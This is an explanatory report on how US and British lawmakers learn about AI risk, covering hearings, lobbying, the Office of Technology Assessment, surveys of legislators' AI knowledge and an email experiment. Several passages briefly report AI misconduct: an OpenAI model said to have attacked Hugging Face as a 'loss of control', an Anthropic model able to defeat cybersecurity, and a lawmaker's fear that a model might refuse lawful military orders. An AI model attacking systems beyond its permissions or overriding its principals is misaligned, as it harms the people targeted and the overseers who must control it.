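# What lawmakers understand about AI risk, and how famous technologists influence what they legislate on

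## How legislatures learn about a new technology, and how influence can be recognised

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the study of the rules and institutions under which people build and use AI. It includes the question of how lawmakers come to understand AI's risks, and how far well-known people in the industry shape what they do about them. By June 2026, legislators in 48 US states had already introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

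Many of the people who vote on such bills say they know little about the technology. They get some of what they do know from the people who build it, including famous technologists, meaning company heads, investors or scientists in AI who are known to the general public, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, or the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Between 2023 and 2026, famous technologists testified to committees, met national leaders, signed open letters and paid for lobbying. Some places then passed laws and others did not. Whether any law passed because of them is harder to establish than press coverage tends to suggest. Establishing it requires some idea of where legislators get their information and what influence would look like.

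### Kinds of AI risk

AI risk covers any harm that AI may cause. Some of these harms are already happening, such as fraud with cloned voices, biased decisions about jobs or loans, and fake sexual images of real people. Others would be catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that disables a country's infrastructure or the loss of human control over AI systems. Warnings about loss of control often concern superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

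The boundary between present and future harms has moved. At a House hearing in July 2026, the California Republican Jay Obernolte spoke of a "loss of control at OpenAI", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By October, public warnings from industry insiders, some about human extinction, had shaken Washington, according to *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, an opinion piece in The New Republic.

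Legislators can learn about some of these risks much more easily than others. The victim of a fake image can explain the harm to a committee in five minutes, and constituents can confirm it. But legislators who want to know whether next year's model will escape its developer's control need information about unreleased systems, and most of the people who have seen such systems work for the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) or recently left them. Lawmakers therefore depend on the industry most for knowledge of the gravest risks.

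### Where a legislator's knowledge comes from

In the US Congress, staff find and sift most of the information. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of research on how congressional staff use science, describes them as gatekeepers between research and policy. Staff may be no better prepared than the members they work for. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staff arrive saying their boss wants to do something on AI, but with no further direction. Hammond's organisation trains conservative staff and helps take senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Other programmes place technologists in members' offices, and critics complain that these fellowships too often have ties to the industry.

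Members also learn from one another. Rutgers' *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) builds on earlier findings that state legislators with scientific training act as trusted sources for their colleagues. The same may be true in Congress. Obernolte co-wrote a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing frontier models, sponsored the bill to put the government's AI testing centre into law, and co-sponsored a bill to revive Congress's technology office, so persuading a member like him could well affect AI legislation more than persuading many others.

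Committee hearings are the most visible and best-studied source of information for lawmakers. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, assembled records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Officials of executive agencies made up a quarter of the witnesses, corporations about 9 per cent, and think tanks and universities a little over 8 per cent. The committee's chair makes the final decision on most invitations, so a witness's presence shows, first of all, that somebody on the committee wanted that witness there. The mix of witnesses depends on what the chair wants from the hearing. When no bill is under consideration, committees call more researchers and officials, whose testimony contains the most analytical information. Once there is a bill, they call more unions, trade associations and membership groups, partly to build a case for it. Ban, Park and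 You stress in *Hearings on the Hill* that hearings also let committees control the story that reaches the public.

Lawmakers also hear from lobbyists. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, though not all of it went on AI. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026), a campaigner against corporate influence, notes that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Moran adds that the press is a weaker check than it was, because local newsrooms have shrunk and technology billionaires have reshaped some national outlets. Company briefings fill part of the gap. Such complaints reflect a fear of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they exist to restrain.

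### The Office of Technology Assessment and the plans to replace it

This fear is much older than AI. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett protested that committees relied for advice on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts his complaint and how Congress responded in 1972 by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA produced about 750 reports and papers over two decades. Committee leaders requested the studies, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved them.

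Congressional staff seem to have valued OTA's work. In a 1990 survey cited by The New Republic, none of the staff who responded called it "not useful", and half called it very useful. Critics said that it was slow, sometimes biased and responsive to only a narrow circle in Congress, and that it duplicated work done elsewhere. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while closure was still a proposal, records the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably absorb many of OTA's duties. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut off OTA's funding, though its statute remained in force. In November 2001, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people, lawmakers at a hearing cited a 1993 OTA report.

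Ban and colleagues measured one effect of the closure by comparing the two House committees that had relied most on OTA with the other committees, before and after 1995. The two committees' invitations to witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24 per cent, rather than rising to make up for the loss. Congress had cut committee staff in the same year, and the researchers suggest that too few people remained to find and prepare expert witnesses. Two committees are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result makes sense because people have to know a subject fairly well to know whom to ask about it.

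Congress now relies mainly on two agencies for advice on technology. The Congressional Research Service writes reports and bill summaries for members. In June 2026 its director told a House committee that the service had tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills to clear a backlog of summaries, and that less than 3 per cent of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. She asked for a recurring $1.6 million for better models and for five data scientists and AI developers. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, opened a technology assessment team in 2019, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace OTA.

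Three proposals from 2026 would go further. Two came in July from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up to study biotechnology. The commission's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft for which it was still seeking sponsors, would give the auditor's technology team a basis in law for ten years and $13.4 million a year. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would give Congress its own source of advice by creating a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, whose office would hold monthly briefings "with contributions from leaders in technology industries". Company heads would therefore have a regular part in that advice.

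The third proposal, a bipartisan bill of 29 October, would revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, the office would have to answer members' requests within 14 days, which addresses the old complaint about slowness. However, the bill doesn't specify any funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* gives the most recent funding request as $6 million, compared with the $22 million a year that OTA cost when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and this one was introduced with about two months of the session left.

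### How a matter reaches the agenda

Information alone does not make a legislature act. The few matters a legislature is seriously considering at any time are its legislative agenda. Agenda-setting is the process by which a matter gets onto the agenda, as distinct from how the legislature then decides it. The standard account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport.

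Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, a worsening statistic or a disaster leads people to see a condition as a problem that government should solve. In the policy stream, specialists propose and revise solutions and discard most of them, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. An issue has its best chance of being taken up when the three streams come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, which closes quickly. Policy entrepreneurs are people or groups who join the streams by investing time and reputation in promoting a problem or a solution. They often have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

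Kingdon also distinguished visible participants, such as presidents, prominent members of Congress and the press, from a hidden cluster of academics, officials and staff. The visible participants mostly affect which subjects come up, and the hidden ones mostly affect which solutions are considered. A film star who testifies about a disease is a visible participant, but the head of an AI company can belong to both groups by attracting press coverage and sending lawmakers draft clauses.

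### Celebrity witnesses before AI

Research on famous witnesses from before the AI hearings mostly concerns entertainers and athletes. Darr and Strine's *A Pentadic Analysis of Celebrity Testimony in Congressional Hearings* counts at least 400 of them since 1969. It reports that earlier scholars largely agree that committees invite celebrities to attract publicity, and that the testimony may do little to change legislation. The journalist Cokie Roberts similarly said in Spokane Public Radio's *Why the appearance of high profile witnesses before Congress is appealing* (2019) that members use celebrities to draw attention to causes that already interest them. If so, members steer celebrities at least as much as celebrities steer them.

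It is unclear whether celebrity witnesses even bring publicity. Strine's *Stars on Capitol Hill* examined hearings from 1973 to 1999 and found no significant difference in New York Times attention between committees that hosted celebrities and committees that did not. *Star Power* (Thrall and colleagues, 2008) studied hundreds of celebrities and concluded that people oversell the average star's power to shape policy agendas through the news. Harvey's *Celebrity Power* (2014), however, found that celebrities who took up an issue produced larger spikes in coverage than politicians did. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Strine measured one newspaper's attention to committees, while Harvey followed coverage of issues over time. A spike is also consistent with Thrall's observation that celebrities appear in hard news only briefly and irregularly.

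Lawmakers also don't reliably attend hearings. The comedian Seth Rogen testified about Alzheimer's disease in 2014 and complained afterwards that only two senators had been there. In *Snubbing Seth Rogen*, Atkinson and DeWitt (2017) found that celebrity witnesses had little effect on members' attendance over a 20-year period. Fame can also count against a witness. The musician David Crosby told the Los Angeles Times (2006) that it brings access in Washington but "makes people dismiss you".

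Company heads may be different. Ridge and colleagues (2019), in *Market Reactions to Non-Market Strategy*, studied how investors respond when firms testify to Congress. Investors responded favourably, according to Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019), especially when the witness was a chief executive and spoke at length. Media coverage did not amplify the effect, so investors were apparently reacting to something other than publicity, perhaps the access that an invitation implies. Still, share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong about what Congress will do.

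Street (2024), in *Do Celebrities Make Policy?*, finds only circumstantial evidence that celebrities change laws. In 2020 the British footballer Marcus Rashford campaigned for free school meals in the holidays, and the government first refused, then gave way. Newspapers credited Rashford, while a minister claimed the change as her own. Street borrows a distinction from the political scientist Lena Partzsch between "power with", where a celebrity supports a campaign already under way, and "power over", where the celebrity changes the outcome. The government's earlier refusal suggests "power over", since reversing it was politically damaging. But members of Parliament had also joined the campaign, possibly because they feared for their own popularity, and the sequence of events cannot show which pressure was decisive.

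### Four steps and four rival explanations

"Influence" is too loose a word for comparing cases. A person who fills a hearing room has achieved something, but much less than a person who gets a statute passed. Four steps separate the possibilities:

1. Attention: the legislature holds hearings or meetings on a matter, or debates it, when it otherwise would not have.
2. A bill introduced: a member formally proposes a law on the matter.
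3. A bill's wording: the text gains, loses or softens a provision in line with what the person wanted.
4. A law enacted: the bill completes the process and takes legal force.

Influence at one step does not imply influence at the next, and a lobbyist may change a bill's wording without attracting any attention. Stopping a law also counts as influence, so someone who persuades a governor to veto a bill has affected the fourth step even though no law results.

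At every step, four other explanations may account for the result. The first is events. In January 2026 the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of AI-generated sexual images sue those responsible. The celebrity Paris Hilton lobbied for the bill, and NOTUS's *Want to Make Something Happen in Congress?* reports that members are enthusiastic about celebrity visitors. But *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) traces the Senate's vote to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, which had generated such images in great numbers. That scandal might well have been enough to get the bill through the Senate without Hilton's lobbying.

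Public opinion could also explain why legislators take an interest in AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Legislators can learn from such polls that AI matters without hearing it from a celebrity, though a celebrity may have helped to shape the opinions polled.

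Money is harder to separate from fame. Street notes that a law firm with revenues of over a billion dollars a year helped the actor Ben Affleck's campaign on Congo. Dougherty and Phillips (2023) use the term "celebrity capture" to describe how interest groups without economic clout or mobilised voters can still affect policy. A technology billionaire has economic clout as well as fame, so fame may have little to do with any success in changing policy.

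The last rival explanation is party or national interest. A committee chair may want a bill because the party promised it or because a foreign competitor is catching up, and may then invite the witness most likely to support it.

An invented example shows how these can combine. In the autumn, an AI company's lobbyists begin visiting a Senate committee whose chair belongs to a party that campaigned on voice-cloning fraud. In January a cloned-voice scam empties pension accounts in the chair's home state, and in February polls show large majorities for a ban. The chair's staff finish a draft bill that month and invite the company's CEO to testify because the company is known to favour it. In March the CEO tells the committee that the country needs a law against voice-cloning fraud. In May the chair introduces a bill and the newspapers credit the CEO, although the testimony may have contributed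 nothing.

Better evidence of influence would show something that rival explanations do not predict. It would be suggestive if a chair who had publicly opposed any such law reversed course within days of a private meeting. Dated drafts would be stronger evidence if a clause that no one else had requested appeared only after the testimony and in the witness's own terms. Politicians' acknowledgements are weaker evidence than they seem. At a hearing in September 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said he could tie proposals in his framework for AI legislation to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses, but he was thanking a panel at the time, and a sponsor gains from presenting a proposal as expert advice. Randomised experiments rule out rival explanations by letting chance decide which lawmakers receive a message. Senate hearings cannot be randomised, so for famous witnesses the argument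 has to rest on dates, drafts and the positions legislators held beforehand.

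## What surveys and interviews show about lawmakers' knowledge of AI

Legislators who already understand AI have less need of a famous technologist to explain it, so it helps to know what they understood beforehand when judging a technologist's influence. The evidence on that is thin. Most surveys of lawmakers' AI knowledge date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 or the few months after it. Nearly all of them relied on lawmakers' ratings of their own knowledge rather than on tests.

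Lawmakers' ratings of their own AI knowledge are hard to compare. In spring 2023, several members of Congress rated their understanding of AI from one to ten for Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*. Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself 1.5, and Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina gave herself eight or nine. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who studied computer science, and Don Bacon of Nebraska, who had read a couple of books on AI, both said about five. Lieu and Bacon probably didn't mean the same thing by it, because someone who has studied computing knows better how much there is to learn and may rate himself lower as a result.

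### Local and state officials in the United States

The largest surveys are of local politicians. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls US officials, questioned 690 of them in October 2020 for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, a study of whether officials approved of particular uses of AI, such as self-driving cars.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked officials how well informed they felt. CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The first wave, between 1 April and 29 May 2022, had 524 completed responses, and the second, between 9 May and 20 June 2023, had another 504. ChatGPT was released about halfway between the two waves.

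Hatz and colleagues asked officials whether they would feel "adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI in their position. In the published results, 54 per cent felt inadequately informed. In the summary of an earlier version of the paper, Hatz and colleagues had reported that 52 per cent felt inadequately informed and 30 per cent adequately informed. Most of these officials also had little reason to study the subject, since 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years.

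Even so, officials' support for regulation grew quickly. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023, with increases from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Over the same year, officials' expectations about AI's specific effects up to 2050, such as those on jobs, surveillance and misinformation, did not change significantly, but the share who expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. General alarm would explain this pattern better than new knowledge of specific harms would. But each wave sampled different people, so the surveys can't show which individuals changed their minds, or why.

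In the survey, officials answered "I don't know" most often on international conflict (26 per cent) and war between great powers (24 per cent).

The main survey of state legislators was published in January 2026, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, but its data are about four years older. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed the questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, as a follow-up to an earlier email experiment. By early 2022, 129 legislative offices in 44 states had replied, so some of the answers may have come from aides.

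Of those who replied, 65 per cent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 73 per cent preferred the statement that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern to the statement that its benefits are tremendous and its risks manageable. The parties disagreed about how to regulate, with 67 per cent of Democrats choosing formal government regulation but only 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom wanted something lighter. They also disagreed about particular uses of AI. For example, 51 per cent of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans.

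The legislators also ranked seven kinds of sources by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Republicans also gave more weight to the public, while Democrats gave more to academics, the federal government and international bodies. But both parties, on average, ranked academics second on AI's ethical and social implications and third on security and economic competition.

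If those preferences still hold, Republicans are likely to be more receptive than Democrats to a company head, and both are likely to give a university scientist a fair hearing. But the legislators were ranking categories of people rather than individuals, when few heads of AI companies were widely known. They were also reporting whom they thought they should listen to, and they may be wrong about who persuades them.

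### British MPs in 2023

The pollster YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23 per cent of the MPs felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society, while 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI. At least a fifth of the sample therefore felt optimistic about AI without feeling that they understood its implications.

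The MPs had even less confidence in the existing regulators, to whom the government of the day planned to leave AI. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* reported that only 6 per cent of MPs believed those regulators had the necessary skills or expertise. The figure was 7 per cent among the governing Conservatives, so doubt about the plan was not partisan.

MPs gave firmer answers to questions about specific uses. Carter reported in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 67 per cent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 57 per cent were comfortable with AI filtering spam or fraud out of email. Most MPs use email and have seen fake images, so they could answer from experience. They split more evenly over AI that decides which online content is harmful: 38 per cent were uncomfortable, 30 per cent were comfortable and 32 per cent took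 neither side or didn't know.

A general election in July 2024 replaced many of these MPs, so the survey is best treated as history.

### The margin of error and the missing replies

The 23 per cent figure represents about 25 of the 108 MPs. If the 108 were a random sample, the standard error would be the square root of 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 108, or about 4 percentage points, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be 1.96 times that, or about 8 points in either direction. The true share would then probably lie between 15 and 31 per cent. (A standard correction for sampling a sixth of all 650 MPs narrows the margin to about 7 points.) Even at 31 per cent, fewer than a third of MPs would have felt they understood AI's implications.

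The 65 per cent figure for state legislators has almost the same margin of error, about 8 points on 129 replies. But fewer than 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part, and the margin's formula assumes that they were a random sample. People who find a subject interesting are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. If 2.4 per cent of the legislators who wanted immediate regulation replied, but only 1.2 per cent of the rest did, a sample with 65 per cent in favour would come from a population with only 48 per cent in favour.

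If the replies were skewed, getting ten times as many with the same skew would shrink the margin of error to less than 3 points, but the estimate would be just as wrong. The low response rate doesn't prove that the replies were skewed, but it means they could have been heavily skewed.

Jacobson and colleagues compared their sample with all state legislators and found the two similar in sex, chamber and length of service. Republicans were overrepresented, at 65 per cent of the sample and 54 per cent of all legislators, but this hardly affects the result on whether to regulate AI now, because the parties agreed on that question. The comparison doesn't cover interest in AI, which is the trait most likely to distort the answers. No legislator from California or Texas took part, which is a serious gap in a survey about technology policy.

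MPs also chose whether to answer YouGov's survey. If those who felt comfortable with AI were more likely to respond, the share of all MPs who felt they understood it was lower than 23 per cent.

### Polls from 2025 and 2026

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a representative sample of Congress or the House of Commons how well its members understand AI. The recent polls are small or poorly documented, and they mostly cover AI use and policy preferences.

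On 2 March 2026 the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll, a recurring anonymous survey of Ohio's legislature, asked members six questions about AI, and 40 replied. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that most respondents used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient. But 38 per cent were undecided about whether government should use AI more, and 39 per cent about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Only 3 per cent thought people should avoid AI.

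The Ohio members differed by party over who should regulate AI. Among Democrats, 73 per cent wanted federal regulation and 7 per cent wanted state regulation. Among Republicans, 28 per cent wanted federal regulation, 40 per cent wanted state regulation and 8 per cent wanted none at all. These percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would make the 7 per cent one person and the 8 per cent two. The gap over federal regulation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller figures mean very little.

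HillFaith (2026), a Christian ministry to congressional staff, announced in February that 57 per cent of House and Senate aides in a CNCT Capitol Pulse poll favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules for AI. HillFaith presented this as a sign of resistance to preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same matter. It also said that more than half of aides used AI at work regularly or sometimes, with senior Republican policy aides among the most frequent users. The 57 per cent figure deserves little weight because the press release omits the sample size and the full wording of the question, and few people would object to a combination described as reasonable.

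Some other parliaments have surveyed their own people to plan training, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026) describes what they found. Zambia's National Assembly sent a questionnaire to all its members and staff. Of those who responded, 59 per cent said they understood the ethical considerations, 47 per cent said they understood the privacy concerns, and 92 per cent wanted continuous training. The assessment also found "widespread misconceptions". Because the figures combine members with staff, they don't show how much the members themselves knew.

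France's National Assembly found in 2025 that 41 per cent of its administrative staff used AI tools, but its survey did not cover members. At the event where this figure was reported, a participant from the UK Parliament guessed that a third of staff and members there were enthusiasts, a third were curious but uncertain, and a third were cynics who thought AI was hype. In Canada, members of the House of Commons had asked for basic training with a focus on risk and protection, which suggests that some legislators know they lack this knowledge.

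### Tests of what legislators know

The survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested the public's knowledge of AI with three factual questions, whose correct answers were face recognition, the company Anthropic, and deepfakes. Only respondents who got all three right counted as having high knowledge. No published study seems to have given legislators a similar test. Even a high score would prove little about the harder parts of the subject, because a legislator who can name Anthropic and recognise a deepfake may still be unable to judge a company's assurance that its next model is safe.

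British MPs have been tested on statistics, which is relevant to AI because experts usually express the gravest risks as probabilities. In late 2011, Ipsos MORI interviewers asked 97 MPs, face to face, for the probability of getting two heads from two spins of a coin, which is 25 per cent. Savanta ComRes repeated the question online with 101 MPs between November 2021 and January 2022, as Masters describes in *Behind the numbers*. In the first survey 40 per cent of MPs answered correctly, and in the second 52 per cent did, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*.

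The Society calls this a likely improvement, but each survey covered only about a hundred MPs, so the 12-point difference could be chance, and MPs who answer online can look things up. The comparison with the public is more reliable. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of the public* reported that one in four of 2,001 British adults answered correctly, about half the rate among MPs.

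MPs did much worse on a harder question. The pollsters told them that a test for a virus wrongly gives a positive result to one in 1,000 people who don't have it, and asked for the probability that someone who has taken the test has the virus. Nobody can work that out without knowing how common the virus is, and Savanta (2022) found that 16 per cent of MPs recognised that they lacked the information. Lawmakers will face the same problem in AI policy. Even if a detector of AI-generated images rarely raises a false alarm, most of its alarms may be false where such images are very rare.

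### What members of Congress worry about

Members' questions to experts show which risks the members have in mind, but not how well they understand those risks. On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and people who deploy AI in large companies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) records a wide range of concerns.

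James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were giving sensitive government data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should forbid AI systems to make pornographic images of real people. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let US forces take lethal action. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the use of AI in the war with Iran and to the energy AI consumes. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people's lives. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was more enthusiastic and wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

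Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us. But he said the government should seriously fund safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work.

The members' worries therefore ranged from present harms to extinction, and a committee considering so many problems has no obvious bill to write. Much of the anxiety about catastrophe came from Anthropic's recent disclosure that its Mythos model could get past conventional cybersecurity, which was why the company had limited it to selected customers. Many members brought this up. They were right to take it seriously, but they had learned of the danger from the company that built the model.

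Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and the youngest member of Congress, had more doubts about Congress than about the technology. He said, "I don't have faith in this institution" to set sensible limits. Teaching members more about AI would not be enough to solve that problem.

### How many lawmakers use AI

In September 2026, more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told reporters they had never or rarely used AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) lists several committee leaders among them. Roger Wicker, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no" when asked about using AI. James Risch, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, does not use it. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he had ever used it.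 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said much the same in late 2025.

These interviews show that some of the people with the most power over legislation have no direct experience of AI. They can't show what share of lawmakers avoid it, because two dozen people are only roughly one in twenty of the country's governors and members of Congress, and reporters do not pick politicians at random. An unnamed Republican senator told Otterbein and colleagues that the number of senators who use AI was "not very high".

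Age explains less of this than the article's title implies. Wicker is 75 and Risch is 83, but Johnson is 54, and Governor Andy Beshear of Kentucky, who uses AI only when a search engine summarises its results, is 48. By contrast, Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia uses AI every day at 79. Don Beyer, a fellow Virginia Democrat who is 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

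Some of the lawmakers weren't sure what counts as use. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse didn't think he used AI, then mentioned the AI answers that appear when he searches Google. Maxine Waters couldn't remember whether she had used it. Self-reported use is an uncertain measure, like self-rated knowledge, and researchers have tried to measure use directly in Britain. *Calls for greater transparency* (2026), from Edinburgh Napier University, describes how a team from the university and Chalmers University of Technology trained software to detect AI-written passages and ran it on about 4,200 motions submitted at Westminster, none of which disclosed any use of AI.

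According to AlphaGalileo's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, the share of motions containing some AI-assisted text rose from close to zero in the 2021–22 session to almost one in ten in 2025–26. The detector used to identify this text made only one mistake when tested on motions from 2021, before the current tools existed. That is good evidence that it seldom raises false alarms, but it doesn't show how much AI-written text the detector misses. The detector also can't show whether the MP, an aide or an outside group used the AI, so an MP who truthfully reports never using AI may still have signed text that a chatbot wrote.

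US Senate rules limit which AI tools people there can try. Until 2026 staff could use chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In March 2026 the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its cybersecurity, approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for official data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The approval does not cover agents, AI systems that carry out a task on their own, often with access to the files on a computer. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) names OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code among the excluded tools. A senator who uses only the approved tools will therefore not see agents at work, although agents are at the centre of the debate over regulation and alarm people most. The House has a separate policy and permits tools from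 four companies, including Anthropic, for specified purposes.

The Senate has reason to be cautious because an AI agent with access to a senator's files could leak them. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, acknowledges that risk but told NPR that incentives matter more, because officials who approve a tool take the blame if it goes wrong and so tend to refuse. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio complained of "crazy rules", though his office already has an AI assistant called Albert. His staff did not answer when NPR asked whether Albert complied with the rules.

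### Whether lawmakers need to use AI to regulate it

Lawmakers disagree about whether they need to use AI to legislate on it. Pallone's office told Axios that members don't have to spend all day with chatbots to see that AI is dangerous, just as nobody has to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia also thinks he can legislate without using AI. He has read a lot about it and trusts his own judgement more than the software. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana says that experience with AI helps Congress legislate on it. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who is older than Kaine, said he uses AI for everything and was astonished that any senator did without it.

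Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, attacked Pallone's heroin comparison, arguing that nobody thinks heroin has benefits worth preserving. He told NPR that a legislator who knows only the harms will probably write a bill that is "all brakes and no steering wheel". His group has an interest in lawmakers liking the industry's products, but the objection is sound as far as it goes. Pallone's comparison supports the claim that AI needs regulation but doesn't help anyone decide which uses a law should leave alone.

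The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Regular use teaches lawmakers what today's products do well and how they fail, such as that a chatbot can draft a decent speech but also invent a quotation. It teaches them almost nothing about how many people lose money to cloned voices, how AI is affecting employment, or how an unreleased model behaves in a laboratory. Lawmakers need statistics, victims' testimony or access to the developer's tests to understand those questions, and Kaine's reading may well be more useful for them than Hickenlooper's daily use.

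Lawmakers who have used AI only a little can also misjudge it. The only AI tool Kaine recalls encountering tries to summarise email chains, and he says it often gets them wrong. Anyone who judged AI by that tool would underestimate the systems that worried participants in the April roundtable. Enthusiastic users can also miss AI's faults. The British MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents, and had to add safeguards after journalists got it to produce some unusual replies, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*.

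The surveys bear only indirectly on the dispute, because none of them tests whether people who use AI know more about it than people who don't. The Ohio poll comes closest. Most of its respondents used AI at work, yet more than a third were still undecided about whether government should use more of it. Without a comparison group of non-users, the poll can't show whether using AI had helped respondents decide.

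Beyer went back to university for a degree in machine learning, which teaches how developers train and test models. Using a chatbot or reading the news doesn't teach this. Few members will do the same. Most are closer to Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, who does not use AI and told Axios that she needs a "primer" on it, especially because of "the scare that we have out there".

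## Experiments on what moves legislators: stories, expert facts and the messenger

Most legislators will learn about AI a little at a time, from an email, a one-page brief or a half-hour meeting with a visitor. Researchers can test the effects of these with randomised experiments.

### Emails to every state legislator

The main experiment of this kind on AI took place in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email.

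Some emails told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one framing AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics and social effects. The emails also invited offices to a webinar for state legislators that December. Schiff and Schiff, who hosted the webinar, measured engagement by clicks on the story or fact sheet and by webinar registration and attendance.

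Engagement was 34 per cent higher among offices that received a story than among the control offices, and 28 per cent higher among those that received expert information. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expertise. This surprised them because so much effort in AI policy goes into supplying legislators with experts. Legislators of both parties engaged as readily when the message was framed around AI's ethical harms as when it was framed around its economic promise.

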